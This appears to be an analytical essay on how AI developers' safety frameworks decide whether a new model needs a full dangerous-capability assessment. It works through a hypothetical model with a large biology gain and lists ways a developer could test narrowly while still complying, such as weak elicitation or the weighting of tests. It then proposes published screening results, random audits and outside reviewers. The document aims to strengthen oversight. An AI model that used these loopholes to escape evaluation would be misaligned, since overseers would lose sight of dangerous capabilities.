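| Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic, with no role named | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, if the model is "significantly more capable". Otherwise not stated |
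| Microsoft, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| NVIDIA | Not stated in the scoring rules | Only at a score of 5, where an independent committee gives approval | Engineers document evaluation results | Model cards include data from the detailed assessment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the automated tests, and leadership decides | The group consists of internal leaders whom leadership appoints | A Capabilities Report | Usually in a system card, though GPT-4.1 had none |
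| EU Code | The developer | Independent evaluators join the full assessment, with exceptions | The developer justifies its trigger points in advance | The EU's AI Office receives a report on the model |

When the companies promise independent review, it mostly comes after the screen. At Microsoft, staff "independent from the model development team" decide during the full assessment whether to involve outside experts. Microsoft also promises to publish a model's risk classification, but only a full assessment produces one. NVIDIA's committee sees only products that have already scored 5. A model may therefore pass the screen and reach customers without anyone independent having reviewed the decision to clear it.

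Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight, which could cover the preliminary screen. But the framework doesn't require a record of the screening result, so an auditor might have nothing to examine.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models and also interprets the policy. Under version 2.2, staff reported possible breaches to the same officer, although the company promised a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Anthropic has since given staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. This makes it easier to report a breach, but staff can report a screening decision as a breach only if there is a rule it might have broken.

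### One invented model under six texts

Suppose a developer has built a language model with three times the effective compute of its predecessor. The predecessor had a full assessment four months ago and was below every capability threshold. Post-training has made the new model much better at biology, but its general reasoning has barely improved. The developer wants to sell it to the public, including in Europe, and the model is large enough for the laws on frontier AI to apply.

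| Text | Full assessment before release | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 (superseded) | Left open: not required, but the officer can order one | "4x", "six months" and "may" |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Left open | "Significantly" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Left open for a new model, required for an update to a deployed one | "Frontier capabilities" and "deployed" |
| NVIDIA | Required if the assessor records undefined capabilities | "Undefined" |
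| OpenAI, 2025 | Left open, though automated tests are compulsory | "Discretion" |
| EU Code | Skipping it is forbidden | The deadline, which is at the latest before the model goes on the market |

The model falls below both limits in Anthropic's old policy. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, and this model made its gain in biology after that. The six-month limit was measured in calendar time, so four months of unusually productive biology training would still have counted as four months.

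Under version 3.4, Anthropic would have to decide whether a large gain in one field makes the whole model "significantly more capable". If so, it would have to publish a risk analysis. Otherwise, the model would not be covered until the next Risk Report.

Microsoft's answer depends on whether the developer treats the model as new or as an update. A new model gets a full assessment if it shows "frontier capabilities" in the six general abilities. A gain in biology might raise the science test results only slightly, so it is unclear whether the invented model would qualify. For a deployed model that has already had a full assessment, Microsoft promises another after "significant fine-tuning that might affect tracked high-risk capabilities". The invented model would meet that description if the company released it as an update.

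The result of NVIDIA's screen depends on how the assessor describes the model, not on effective compute or the date of the last assessment. "Undefined capabilities" fits a general-purpose language model better than "text generation", so the text, properly applied, requires the detailed assessment. However, that assessment scores hazards in the product and focuses less on weapons than the other companies' full assessments do.

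OpenAI's automated tests cover biology directly, so they are the most likely of the companies' screens to detect the gain. The Safety Advisory Group would still decide whether to ask for a deep dive.

The EU Code gives the clearest protection. Its exemptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" wouldn't apply to biological risk, because the new model scores higher on the relevant benchmarks. For an update to a model already on the market, the developer would need a new full assessment only if the change materially undermined its earlier conclusion about risk, which a large gain in biology probably would.

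Of the six texts, Anthropic's old policy set the most precise numerical limits and most clearly permitted skipping a full assessment of this model. Precise limits make a decision easier to check, but they don't help if the developer measures the wrong thing.

### Narrower testing that still complies

A company breaches its text if it leaves out something the text requires, but it can test less than a reader would expect and still keep every promise. The invented model shows five places where a developer can do this. The table pairs an example of each with a similar action that would be a breach.

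| Where there is room | Complies with the text | Breaches the text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Comparing a new model with one whose risks the company analysed only briefly in a system card (Anthropic 3.4) | Comparing it with the previous release when that release had no full assessment (Anthropic 2.2) |
| Mix of tests | Giving biology a small weight in the average (Anthropic 2.2) | Leaving one of the six abilities out of the screen (Microsoft) |
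| Elicitation | Screening a model with one attempt per question and no tools (Anthropic 2.2) | Running a full assessment only on a version with safety training that hides its abilities (Anthropic 2.2) |
| Undefined trigger words | Deciding that a model that only equals the best rivals lacks "frontier capabilities" (Microsoft) | Finding that a model has frontier capabilities and skipping the full assessment (Microsoft) |
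| Product label | Restricting a product's use so that its score falls from 5 to 4 (NVIDIA) | Moving a product from transport to defence and releasing it without a business unit leader's approval (NVIDIA) |

The mix of tests could explain the invented model's 3x figure, if the developer had measured it after post-training. Suppose the model improved tenfold in biology and twofold in everything else. In a weighted geometric mean, giving biology a weight of one-quarter produces a combined advance of about 3x. A weight of one-half produces about 4.5x, enough to require a full assessment under the old policy, which allowed either weight.

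Elicitation probably gives a developer the most discretion of the five. Changing only the harness raised Astra's best score on a puzzle benchmark by 37 points, and a company can justify a simple set-up by citing cost or consistency. Anthropic's old policy set demanding rules for elicitation in a full assessment but none for the screen. Microsoft likewise sets elicitation rules only for the full assessment, in which testers have to extrapolate to the resources of a realistic attacker.

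When a text is ambiguous, the company often decides what would count as a breach. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to resolve unintended ambiguities "in accordance with the Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO's judgment" and to aim to clarify them in its next update. The rule is practical because someone has to decide before the next revision, but it also meant that a doubtful reading counted as correct once either of them adopted it. Anthropic's yearly outside review of procedure could do little about this.

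None of this is evidence that a company has used its discretion to avoid testing. A small budget or an honest mistake could produce the same narrow screen. Discretion can also lead to more testing, as when Anthropic ran tests on Claude Opus 4.1 that its policy didn't require. But an outsider who has only the text and the company's statement that it complied can't tell these cases apart.

### How common is this kind of discretion?

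In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

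Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
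| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The first and last rows matter most for screening. Governance includes who decides, and a company could improve a great deal there by copying its competitors. Analysis and evaluation includes the thresholds companies use to measure risk, but even the best practices combined reach only 28% in this area. Better rules for when to test will therefore need new work as well as wider use of existing rules.

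Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The researchers accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. They conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

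The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do, and whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. Scoring also involves judgement, though readers can check it against the published quotations. The benchmark comes from the risk management framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues. Campos and Papadatos also co-wrote the study, so a low score partly means that a company organises its safety work differently from how they recommend. The study predates the 2026 rewrites by Anthropic and Microsoft. The finding about discretion depends less on the choice of benchmark than the percentages do, because anyone can look up the phrases.

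### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 gives legal weight to a large developer's own wording, because the company must publish a framework and can be fined for violating it. Stelling and colleagues report that the fine can reach $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. Precise promises are easier to enforce, since a court could compare the numbers if a company promised a full assessment at 4x and skipped it at 5x, whereas a company that promised one for a "significantly more capable" model could argue about the meaning of "significantly". The law could therefore encourage companies to replace numbers with adjectives, although there is no evidence that this is why Anthropic dropped its 4x threshold. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says it addresses the requirements of laws such as Senate Bill 53 in separate compliance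 frameworks. A company might then break a promise in its better-known policy without violating its legally required framework. Williams and Freund point out that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for Senate Bill 53, so weaknesses in how companies draft them can carry over into regulation.

### Numerical triggers and fixed intervals

A numerical trigger avoids much of the dispute over definitions, but the hypothetical model stayed below both of Anthropic's thresholds. A better rule would apply the limit to each dangerous field separately and measure the advance after post-training. A tenfold gain in biology would then lead to a full assessment, regardless of the model's progress in coding.

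Screening for more fields produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer screens for five fields, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The developer in the first section's example has 18 harmless models a year, so it would run about four unnecessary full assessments, costing roughly 200 units. This would add substantially to the strict screen's cost of 320 units, but screening would still be much cheaper than testing everything.

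Numbers also go out of date. When Anthropic dropped its 6x safety buffer in 2024, it explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. This is a better reason to review a number every year than to have none, because a company that changes a published number has to do so in public.

A fixed interval is harder to misapply, since it requires only a calendar, but it ignores how much a model has changed. Under a three-month rule, the invented model's line would be tested at months three and six, so biology training in month four would not be tested until after the release. The rule also burdens companies with many products. Fully assessing five models on sale every three months would take 5 × 4 × 50 = 1,000 units a year, as much as fully assessing all 20 models in the example once.

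Short intervals can also make the tests worse, as Anthropic found with its three-month deadline. Anthropic introduced a coverage date in its Risk Reports so that staff didn't have to add very recent changes on short notice. A testing schedule could partly solve the problem in the same way, by fixing the date on which the developer selects the model and leaving a month or more to test it properly.

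### Publishing the screening result

A developer could add a few lines to each system card stating the reference model, the measured advance in each field, the tests and settings, and who made the decision. For the hypothetical model, outsiders would then see the tenfold gain in biology as well as the modest average. They could also see whether a company had changed its reference model or the weights in its average between releases.

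This would cost little, because a company that has applied its screen already has the information. Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Anthropic allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety, among other reasons, and an effective-compute figure might tell competitors how quickly the company was progressing. A range, such as "between 2x and 3x", would protect some of that information and still show readers how close the model came to the limit. Scores on general benchmarks reveal little that would help anyone make a weapon, though a company might have good reason to withhold detailed biology results.

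Publishing a score doesn't correct a bad measurement. If weak elicitation made the score too low, readers could identify the problem only if the company also described its set-up. They usually couldn't repeat the test on an unreleased model.

### Full assessments for a random sample

Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal for spot checks could become a rule that a developer must fully assess a few of the models its screen has cleared. Applied to one company for one year, such a rule would be a poor way to find dangerous models, as the example in the first section showed.

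It becomes more useful for measuring the screen. If five companies with similar screens each checked three cleared models a year, they would have 30 results after two years. If all 30 checks found no danger and the full assessments were reliable, the companies could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of cleared models were dangerous. The programme would cost the five companies 750 units a year together. Their screens currently differ too much for this calculation to hold, so the companies would first have to agree on a common test.

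Random selection also makes a careless screen riskier for the developer, because it can't know in advance which low scores will be checked. Someone outside the development team would have to make the draw, after the developer had recorded all its screening results. Security audits already use sampling. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the audits of its security programme to include "a sampling-based audit" of whether its controls worked, but it had no such audit for its screen.

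### An outside decision-maker

The most direct way to address the problem of self-assessment is to have an outside body apply the screen or review the company's decision. Anthropic supports a form of this for the whole industry, writing that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to provide risk analyses and whether those analyses were adequate.

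Such a body would need expertise, secure access to unreleased models and enough independence to give an unwelcome answer. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports set a demanding standard of independence. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers also shouldn't depend entirely on business from Anthropic and similar companies. Few organisations with experience of dangerous-capability evaluations are likely to meet all these conditions.

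Outside review also adds delay. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. Waiting a month for each of 20 models a year would remove much of the benefit of a quick screen. A short screening record should take much less time to review, but reviewers will have one only if the developer is required to produce it.

The outside body could have a more limited power, modelled on the one Anthropic's old policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer. It could order a full assessment of a model that the company had cleared, but it couldn't exempt a model that met the criteria. Its mistakes could then lead to an unnecessary assessment but never remove a required one. The same body could draw the random sample. Until such a body exists, a company could give the power to order full assessments to internal experts who are independent of the development team,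 as Microsoft already does with the choice of outside evaluators. These experts would still work for the company, but they could start with its next model.
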